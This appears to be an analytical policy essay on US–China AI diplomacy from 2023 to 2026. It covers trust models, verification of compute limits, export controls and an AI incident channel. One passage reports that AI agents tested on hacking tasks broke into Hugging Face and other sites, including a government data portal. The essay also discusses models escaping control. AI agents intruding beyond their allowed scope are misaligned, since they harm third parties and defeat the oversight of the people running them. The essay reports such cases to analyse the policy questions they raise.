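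None of this shows how likely either government thinks a disaster is. A government may privately be more or less worried than its public talk of winning, or lack of it, suggests. Roussel and colleagues see signs that people are taking the risk more seriously, including a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But much of their evidence is polls and open letters, and governments will make the decisions. An untrustworthy government that put the chance of disaster at 2% would still get a payoff of 3.72 from exploiting its rival, against 3 from restraint.

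### Keeping the lead or giving up the race

People who take the danger seriously still disagree about what the United States should do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the country should compete fiercely. He wrote that a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical time, use the extra months for safety work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

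The models partly support Aschenbrenner's argument that an American lead would make the world safer. Roussel and colleagues find that rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which leaves the leader little time to respond if the follower breaks an agreement. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not go to war to stop the American project and that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable losses.

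Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive lead, but they reach the opposite conclusion, that each state should prefer that nobody builds it. They argue that rivals would have strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

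Their numerical example, read as their text requires, gives each state a payoff of 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. The trust threshold is then 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%, so inspections could miss a lot and still support an agreement.

That low threshold depends on what Katzke and Futerman assume states want. They model states that put survival and security first, as the advocates of racing say America does. This leaves out the untrustworthy state, which might value dominance above mutual restraint and believe its engineers could keep control. Their argument is convincing for two frightened governments that want only security, but less convincing for a government that suspects its rival of wanting more.

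Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a race for monopoly and a voluntary pause. They argue that satellites would easily spot an American crash programme, and that China would respond without waiting for the result. They call a treaty without verification "toothless", because armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a pause and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They prefer to rely on the threat of sabotage, which would also give each state the leverage to demand inspections. But preparations to disable a rival's data centres would look much like preparations for a wider attack, so they could worsen the security dilemma.

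### What inspectors could see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a severe AI scare could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but that they might still cooperate only if each could check on the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade such checks. Most proposals for checks focus on hardware, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

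New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore track each chip from the factory to the data centre. At present, no state could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

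Inspectors could also monitor chips in declared data centres by installing cameras, measuring the flow of power and data, and rerunning parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If they were still unsure what the chips were doing, they could have the power turned off. Some checks could be built into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement under which states would add such features to many of their data-centre chips. A state that failed to prove its compliance would expect the others to retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves.

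Hidden chips are a major problem for verification. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Small sites will matter more if better methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for these sites to be the first part of verification to fail. They considered only whether verification is technically possible, not whether Washington or Beijing would allow it.

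Ideas are even harder to check than small data centres. A better training method can fit in a short file or an engineer's memory, and a government could respect a limit on large training runs while looking for methods that don't need them. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can do in laboratories closed to foreigners. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research.

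Inspections can also reveal too much. If inspectors see enough to be sure that a state is complying, they may also learn how to attack it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, blame this problem for the rarity of arms control. It is worst when civilian and military uses of a technology look alike and both are widespread, as they are with AI in general. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a superintelligence project, because it would be huge and could be kept separate from the computers that run military systems. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites or to use far less compute.

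The more a state can gain by cheating, the more likely the checks must be to catch it. In the earlier example, a secret weapons programme was worth 3 if it stayed hidden and −6 if it was discovered, so a hostile state would cheat if the chance of discovery was below one-third. If a secret AI programme is worth 10 when hidden and still −6 when discovered, the state will cheat if that chance is below 62.5%.

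Even a well-monitored pause may become harder to keep. In Gan's example, both states stop improving their models but compute keeps doubling every six months, so the later a state starts to cheat, the faster it progresses. After two years, the follower could catch up with the frozen frontier in under six months instead of 12. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

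If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months instead of 19, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. The 19 months would rise to about 25 if each state also carried out safety research that the other could verify. A cap on chip production, which some proposals include, should help the agreement last longer. *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, includes a five-year pause.

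### Six gestures compared

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It sorts signals by when the sender bears the cost. A public pledge harms the sender only if the sender breaks it. Other signals impose a cost immediately or over many years, and some impose an early cost that the sender can later recover.

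Pledges are the least useful of these for reassurance. Yoder notes that a leader who breaks a promise to make a concession to an adversary may suffer little for it at home, because hawkish voters did not want the concession. The table gives rough judgements comparing six gestures that are more concrete than pledges.

| Gesture | What the sender gives up | Can the rival check it? | Can the sender undo it? |
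|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Some embarrassment and a few secrets | Only with evidence of its own | It can stop sending them at any time |
| Shared safety tests | Little, unless they help the rival build better models | Yes, by running them | Not once it has shared them |
| Domestic AI rules | Some speed in its own laboratories | The text, but not always the enforcement | Yes, by repealing or ignoring them |
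| Chip sales | Part of its lead in compute | Yes, because it receives the chips | Only by stopping later deliveries |
| Outside inspectors | Secrets | Yes, at the sites they visit | Yes, but the rival would notice at once |
| A training pause | Months of progress | At large declared sites, but not at small hidden ones | Yes, within days |

Notifying a rival about AI incidents does little to show good intentions, since a hostile government could report minor accidents and hide serious ones. A notice is more informative when a government admits to something its rival could not have found out. The main use of these notices may be practical, because a prompt warning could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack.

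Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, and argue that it would signal a wish to avoid a race. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues also say that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. If that is right, even a hostile state would share its safety research, so its rival should learn little about its intentions. Sharing would still make a disaster less likely, which is a better reason to do it.

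One advantage of domestic AI rules is that their value to a government depends less on what its rival does. Suppose a law requires laboratories to test new models for dangerous skills. A safety-minded government values the law at 1 because it protects the country's own citizens. A government seeking dominance values it at −1 because it slows the laboratories down. The safety-minded government will pass the law even if it is 95% sure that its rival is hostile. The government seeking dominance might pass it to win trust, but if it could gain 3 by exploiting a trusting rival and sees only a 10% chance of finding one, its expected gain is 0.3, which is less than the 1 it loses from the law. Domestic policy could therefore be a starting point when two governments trust each other too little to make any foreign concessions. Between 1985 and 1987, Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile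 and relaxed the limits on Jewish emigration. Neither step affected Soviet missiles, but Western trust in Soviet intentions grew.

A government's domestic AI rules are good evidence for a rival only if the rival believes they reflect the government's aims abroad. A government may regulate AI companies because it fears accidents, or because it wants to control what citizens read and what laboratories build. If 60% of trustworthy governments and 40% of untrustworthy ones would pass the same law, a rival that thinks a government is 30% likely to be trustworthy should raise that estimate only to 39% when the law passes.

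Strict rules may also help the rival catch up, in which case their value depends on what the rival does. In Gan's example, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one in the world, because a racing follower can catch up when the systems are most capable.

Selling chips involves a larger sacrifice, which the buyer can confirm by counting the chips. A seller planning to exploit its rival would be reluctant to strengthen it, but might still sell for the money. Selling below the market price, or selling chips that domestic companies also want, would therefore be more convincing. In Gan's example, however, if sales gave the follower as much compute as the leader, deterring the follower from breaking a later agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

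Of the six, a training pause probably requires the largest sacrifice from a leader, but it is weak evidence of long-term intentions because the leader can end it quickly. If compute keeps growing during the pause, the leader can also recover some of the lost progress after restarting. Inspectors could not prevent a restart, but they would make a pause more convincing. To resume training at a declared site, a government would have to expel them or restart in front of them, and either would give the rival some warning.

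## What the United States and China have offered each other on AI

Washington and Beijing have not tried the two most demanding of these gestures, outside inspectors and a training pause. Between November 2023 and December 2026, they offered each other talks, declarations, a channel for reporting incidents and permission to sell chips. Meanwhile, the United States kept tightening its other controls on what China could buy.

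### Talks and declarations under Biden

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The agreement required almost no concessions. The United States kept the controls on AI chips that it had tightened a month earlier, and neither leader accepted any limit on what his country's laboratories could build.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and there was no joint statement. A week earlier, the United States had revoked licences under which Intel and Qualcomm sold chips to Huawei. Each government probably learned more about what worried the other. It learned very little about whether the other would exploit its restraint, because a hostile government would also have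 sent officials, if only to find out how much the other side knew. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was more specific than a promise to talk, but it required little of either side. Neither government had shown any wish to leave that decision to a machine, and human control had been American policy since 2022. Neither government could check the other's compliance, because states guard the software in their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else.

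The Lima statement may still have eased the two governments' doubts about each other's beliefs on this one subject, the kind of doubts Acharya and Ramsay describe, although talk often fails to help in their model. It did not ease the contest over chips. Two weeks later, Washington restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and blacklisted about 140 companies. The next day, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons.

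### A world body and a trade truce

China made its main offer of 2025 to all countries. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in that city. China would have had to pay for offices and staff, but hosting would also have given it influence over the rules. It therefore had about as much reason to propose the organisation if it wanted dominance as if it wanted safety. Washington was not interested, and in September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

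The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 included measures that affect AI. The United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended for a year new controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Each side could easily check the other's compliance because its own companies would notice if deliveries stopped.

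This was a bigger concession than anything in the Biden years, but it was weak evidence of good intentions. Each side withdrew a measure only weeks old in return for the other doing the same, and could restore it if the other cheated. The drawback of strict reciprocity is that even a hostile government will cooperate on those terms. The truce has lasted, though the two governments have renewed it cautiously. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports an extension to 10 January 2027, only two months past the end of the original year.

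### Why Beijing was wary of American chips

Chip sales looked like a more promising signal. In April 2025, Trump blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls, but he let them resume in July. In December he also allowed sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

The terms of the sales made them less reassuring. Trump required 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales to go to the US government, which gave him a financial reason to approve them whatever his intentions toward China. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said on television in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. A government planning to keep China weak could have sold the chips just to create that dependence, since a country that relies on foreign chips suffers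 more when the supplier stops selling.

Beijing acted as if it believed this. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026, Chinese customs reportedly blocked imports of the H200 for a time.

China might refuse to buy American chips if it doubts that Washington will keep supplying them. Suppose buying the chips is worth 5 to China because its laboratories could train better models now, but China would lose 8 if Washington later cut off the supply, because its own chip industry would have fallen behind in the meantime. If *r* is the probability of a cut-off, buying is worth 5 − 8*r*, so China should refuse when *r* is above 5/8, or about 63%. Washington had blocked the H20 and then released it three months later, so a high estimate of *r* was not unreasonable.

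The chip sale could do little to create trust, because China needed some trust before it would accept the chips. Washington could also limit its risk, because exporters still needed licences, which the government could stop issuing.

### Escaped agents

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led mainly to new trade arrangements, including a Board of Trade that would negotiate tariff cuts. Neither side made a concession on AI that the other could have used to judge its intentions. Officials from the two countries began a formal discussion of AI four months later, in September. The Chinese commerce ministry described it as their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

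During those months, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, caused the kind of incident both governments had reason to fear. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

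The same thing could happen between rivals. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory got into the control system of a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might have a few hours to decide whether it was the start of an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

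Neither government seems to have named a particular incident as its reason for wanting an alert channel, but the timing and a Chinese commentary on the talks are both consistent with an incident having prompted it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, described the channel as a first step towards making sure both sides would know quickly if a model got out of control or escaped.

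### The Washington summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, their governments' chief trade negotiators, led the September talks the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Diplomats and security officials had attended the 2024 talks in Geneva. The change gave AI a place in the most active channel between the two countries but also tied it to tariffs and chips, so the AI talks could stop if the trade truce breaks down. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and who would attend, and its spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

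The summit ended on 25 September with two agreements on AI, one to set up a regular dialogue and the other a channel for incidents. The White House listed them in a fact sheet, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own list. The following comparison draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), *Urgent* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and The Straits Times.

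| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, a term it said both sides had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To meet on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
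| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The two versions match closely apart from the names. Each government could use its preferred term without the other having to object, much as the Shanghai Communiqué let both sides sign without settling who governed Taiwan. The difference could still cause trouble once the channel is in use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near superintelligence in the researchers' sense, so an American official who wanted to avoid reporting a similar attack could claim that it was not an SI incident, even though the administration plainly uses the term for AI in general.

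Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff it on each side. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

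Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted firmer rules. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the two sides first needed to agree on what counted as a major risk and which behaviour by a model amounted to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents a government had to report, how soon, what information it had to share, and what would happen if it didn't. Yuyuan Tantian also called for more countries to take part, as China had proposed in Shanghai the year before. A duty to report, with a penalty for failing to do so, would be a more demanding commitment than a telephone line, but Yuyuan Tantian is close to the Chinese government and has reason to present Beijing as the more serious party.

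### What an alert could prove

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two governments exchanged messages. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. The message made a misunderstanding less likely, but it did not make either government trust the other's wider aims, and both went on building missiles.

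A hotline also fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. So it matters who staffs the AI channel and whether they are obliged to respond.

An alert is also more reassuring when it comes with evidence that is hard to fake. Suppose AI agents from one country disrupt hospitals in the other, and officials there think there is a 40% chance that the disruption is deliberate. The responsible government would promptly report 80% of real accidents, but it would also claim an accident after 60% of deliberate attacks, to gain time. The claim alone should therefore lower the officials' estimate only to 33%. Now suppose the government sends the agents' activity logs with its claim. Because the logs would be hard to fake, it would send both after 50% of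 accidents but only 10% of attacks. The officials' estimate should then fall from 40% to about 12%.

A company would resist handing over such logs because they could reveal how its models work, and a government may not have them. Rules agreed beforehand would make it easier to send the logs in time. Without such rules, a government could use the channel to send a quick denial, but it would do so whether it was guilty or innocent.

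Setting up the channel was a sensible precaution, but it was a poor test of intentions because a government that wanted to win the race would also want to avoid an accidental war. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

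### A speech and a rule in the same week

American pressure continued between the summits. In October, Beijing protested US sanctions on five Chinese firms linked to a former Google engineer whom the United States accuses of stealing trade secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round of cooperation to see the two countries exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also repeated the plan for a channel to report serious incidents, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Exchanging test methods would make accidents less likely, though both kinds of government have reason to want fewer accidents.

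Six days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computers abroad. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, American suppliers will need permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese firms use more computing power than roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Data centres, overseas chip manufacturers and exporters must look more closely at who owns their customers.

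Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so a limit this low also covers many ordinary commercial uses. A cluster of 330 chips is far too small for satellites to find, so the department will have to rely on data centres to know their customers and report honestly. Inspectors would face the same difficulty under an agreement to limit AI.

The National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent heads, directed the Commerce Department to develop the rule. Bessent, who is in charge of the AI dialogue, thus also helped tighten the controls that Beijing most resents, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that the rule violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take necessary measures. He was probably referring to the wider trade truce, because the AI agreements published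 in September contained no promise about chips.

The Commerce Department said the rule was bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips, which would mean it closed a gap in an old policy and revealed no new hostility. Beijing could also conclude that Washington would keep restricting its computing power however well the talks went. The timing does not show which reading is right, because a scandal at Nvidia may explain it. The company's head, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week over his ties to a Chinese executive, the former head of the Singapore firm Megaspeed. The United States suspects Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Rush Doshi, who advised Biden on China, said the controversy had driven the rule.

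If Doshi is right, Chinese officials could easily have mistaken a reaction to a domestic scandal for a deliberate message. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model shows how retaliation after such a misreading can start a conflict. China did not retaliate in a way that stopped the summit. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. The welcome suggested that Xi valued the relationship, but it gave little evidence of his plans for AI.

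### Human control in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this.

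The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. This remark is compatible with Bessent's version but does not commit either country to any limit on weapons. Xi may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have turned a broad remark into a specific promise.

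Even Bessent's version leaves much open. His first phrase covers every military decision that AI makes, while his second covers only major actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If an officer had two minutes to approve a computer's list of 80 targets, a person would be involved, but the computer would in practice have made the decision.

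The commitment also fits what both armed forces already want to do. American policy requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September, five days after the Washington summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's report that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. The understanding, as Bessent described it, does not require either side to give up any of this. Nor could either side check the other's compliance, since an outside observer cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

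The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was precise and both governments put it in writing. The reported 2026 understanding covers far more military activity but is less precise, and the public knows about it mainly from an interview with an American minister. Trump spoke on 20 November of "joint guardrails" and had earlier told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety. He did not identify in either remark a rule that a laboratory or an army would have to follow.

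### The meeting due in November

The officials' AI dialogue promised in September seems to have been separate from the Shenzhen summit, although Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue and The Straits Times treated the leaders' meeting as the next AI safety talks. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two governments had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the dialogue as due that month, and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system.

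By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place, and no results were public. Officials may have met quietly or postponed it. Either way, neither an agreed definition of an incident nor a working channel was publicly known. Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, said on 3 December that he hoped 2027 would be a "year of implementation", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but the phrase also fits the AI agreements.

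### How much Beijing could have learned

Each of these steps was weak evidence on its own, but weak evidence can add up. The next table shows how the steps could change Beijing's belief that the United States is trustworthy, starting from a probability of 30%. It uses rough judgements of how likely a trustworthy and an untrustworthy American government would each be to take each step. The last column gives the updated probability, which is the starting point for the next row.

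| American step | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Beijing's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI, 2023–24 | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | 95% | 85% | 34% |
| Suspension of the wider blacklist, 2025 | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| Permission to sell the H200, 2025 | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | 95% | 85% | 44% |
| Rule on remote access, 2026 | 60% | 85% | 36% |
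| Understanding on military AI, 2026 | 95% | 90% | 37% |

After three years, Beijing's belief has risen by seven points and is still below the 50% trust threshold in the original illustration. The rule on remote access cancels most of what the earlier steps achieved. Someone who thinks the rule mainly concerned smuggling might put the chance that a trustworthy government would issue it at 80% instead of 60%, which would raise the final belief to 44%, still below the threshold. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and as coming from one sender, but Biden took the first two and Trump the rest, so Beijing might reasonably give the earlier ones less weight.

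Washington had no better evidence about China than Beijing had about the United States. Beijing joined the same talks, proposed an organisation it would host and suspended an export control on metals in return for an equal concession. A country that trails in AI also has reason to cooperate until it catches up, as Yoder argued about rising states. The American permission to sell the H200 to China came closest to a costly signal, because it could have reduced the American lead in compute. But the fee, the chip's age and the talk of Chinese dependence weakened that signal.

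The talks did not loosen the controls on chips either. On 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, according to HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). On 1 December, China's commerce ministry listed the American measures since the Busan truce that it objected to. World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that they included the rule on remote access, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, proposed limits on American investment and more than 20 actions by the US telecommunications regulator. The list leaves out China's own restrictions, but its main items on AI are real. Members of Congress were meanwhile trying to write stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill.

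None of the published agreements limits spending, the number of chips or the pace of training. Bessent was asked on CNBC how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI and still win the race. He called these two very different matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

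## Whether Washington's hawkish record makes its offers on AI credible

The gestures of 2023 to 2026 were weak evidence of American intentions, whoever made them. A president's reputation can still affect how much he can offer and how his rival interprets the offer. Yao (2026) argues in *Why the Trump-Xi rapport is just as critical as geopolitical structure* that Donald Trump's first-term trade war protects him from criticism at home, as anti-communism protected Nixon, and that he may be the only American politician who can risk being flexible towards Beijing. This holds only if Americans see Trump as a hawk persuaded by the facts, and they may instead see him as a dealmaker who would have signed something anyway.

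### A hawk or a dealmaker?

Trump has long put pressure on China. By November 2018 his tariffs covered more than $250 billion of Chinese goods, and his vice-president, Mike Pence, had accused Beijing of interfering in American politics, according to WAAY's *CNN projects Democrats gain control of House*. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and his AI plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

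Trump has hardly ever attacked Xi Jinping himself. Kevin Xu, who once helped prepare White House visits to China, says in ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* (2026) that Trump has praised Xi more consistently than any other world leader. Trump has approved the sale of H200 chips and withheld a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he calls a "negotiating chip" with Xi.

A change of course does not disqualify him, because a hawk's advantage comes from doing something unexpected. That advantage depends on whether voters think he would have refused a bad agreement. In the earlier example, voters gave an agreement with the rival a 0.4 chance of being good, and a hawk seldom proposed a bad one. A dealmaker also wants the credit, the sales or the ceremony, so suppose he would propose a good agreement with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.6.

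| | Voters see a hawk | Voters see a dealmaker | Voters think either equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agreements proposed (of 40) | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| Bad agreements proposed (of 60) | 6 | 36 | 21 |
| Chance that a proposed agreement is good | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Voters who cannot tell whether a president is a hawk or a dealmaker would still support his first agreement. But dealmakers propose more agreements than hawks do, so the first proposal would raise voters' belief that he is a dealmaker from 50% to 64%, and a second would raise it to 76%. Trump does little to discourage this belief. According to Brookings' *Trump, Xi, and the false hope of a grand bargain*, he has always prided himself on being the ultimate dealmaker.

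Trump's reputation as a dealmaker has mixed effects in Beijing. Chinese officials can treat his tariffs as an opening bid rather than as proof that he wants to keep China down for good, but they can also treat his compliments as bargaining. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, recalls that in early 2020 Trump went from celebrating a trade agreement with China to blaming the country for the pandemic and for spoiling his re-election.

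### Three meetings with Kim Jong Un

Trump had already tried a sudden reversal with North Korea. In 2017 he threatened the country with "fire and fury" and mocked its leader, Kim Jong Un, as "Little Rocket Man". In June 2018 he met Kim in Singapore, the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. Kim signed a general commitment to work towards removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula. Trump announced that he would suspend large military exercises with South Korea, which surprised the South Korean government.

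Few Republicans objected strongly when Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in 2018. When Barack Obama said as a candidate in 2007 that he would meet North Korea's leader without preconditions, opponents in both parties called him naive. The contrast fits the hawk's advantage, the idea that hawkish leaders face less opposition at home when they seek peace with a rival. But Republicans also had partisan reasons to defend their own president, and the Singapore statement never needed a vote in Congress.

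The talks failed over the details. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main economic sanctions. Trump wanted other sites included and left without an agreement. They met again that June at the border between the Koreas, but talks between their officials broke down in October, and North Korea kept its weapons.

Trump said that he and Kim "fell in love" through their letters, but Kim could not learn from them what Washington would do once he had destroyed plants that he could not quickly rebuild. A mistake might have ended his rule, so he needed a great deal of trust before acting, while Trump could resume the military exercises whenever he liked. Kim may also never have meant to disarm, in which case no president could have done better. Trump's reputation may have helped him open the talks at little political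 risk, but it did not help the two sides agree on who should give up what first. An AI agreement that required either country to stop a training run would raise the same problem.

### What voters would accept

Polls from 2026 suggest that voters would let a president make an AI agreement with China, as long as he did not offer chips in return. In May, Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters whether Trump should negotiate one, and 77% said yes and 9% said no, according to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned. The question's wording helps explain the result, because it included the statement that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" and left out anything the United States might have to give up.

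YouGov polled 1,000 voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The poll gave respondents arguments for and against such sales, and 58% wanted to prohibit all AI chip sales to China, including 67% of Republicans and half of Democrats. Yet 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal in Beijing that would increase economic cooperation, and only 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. The think tank classed 39% of respondents as "China Hawks" because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Even this group preferred a deal, by 55% to 24%.

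Most voters thus oppose the one American gesture on AI that came close to being a costly signal.

Americans have become less hostile to China. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report that the share of Americans calling China an enemy in Pew surveys fell from 42% in 2024 to 28% in January 2026. The January figure was 44% among Republicans and 14% among Democrats. In March, 71% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats were confident that Trump could make good decisions about China.

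Republicans are thus more hostile to China and more willing to trust Trump's judgement of it, so his endorsement could help an agreement win support where it most needs it. The figures do not show whether they trust him because of his record on China or because he leads their party. Democrats need less persuading that the United States should deal with China, but few would take his word that a particular agreement was safe.

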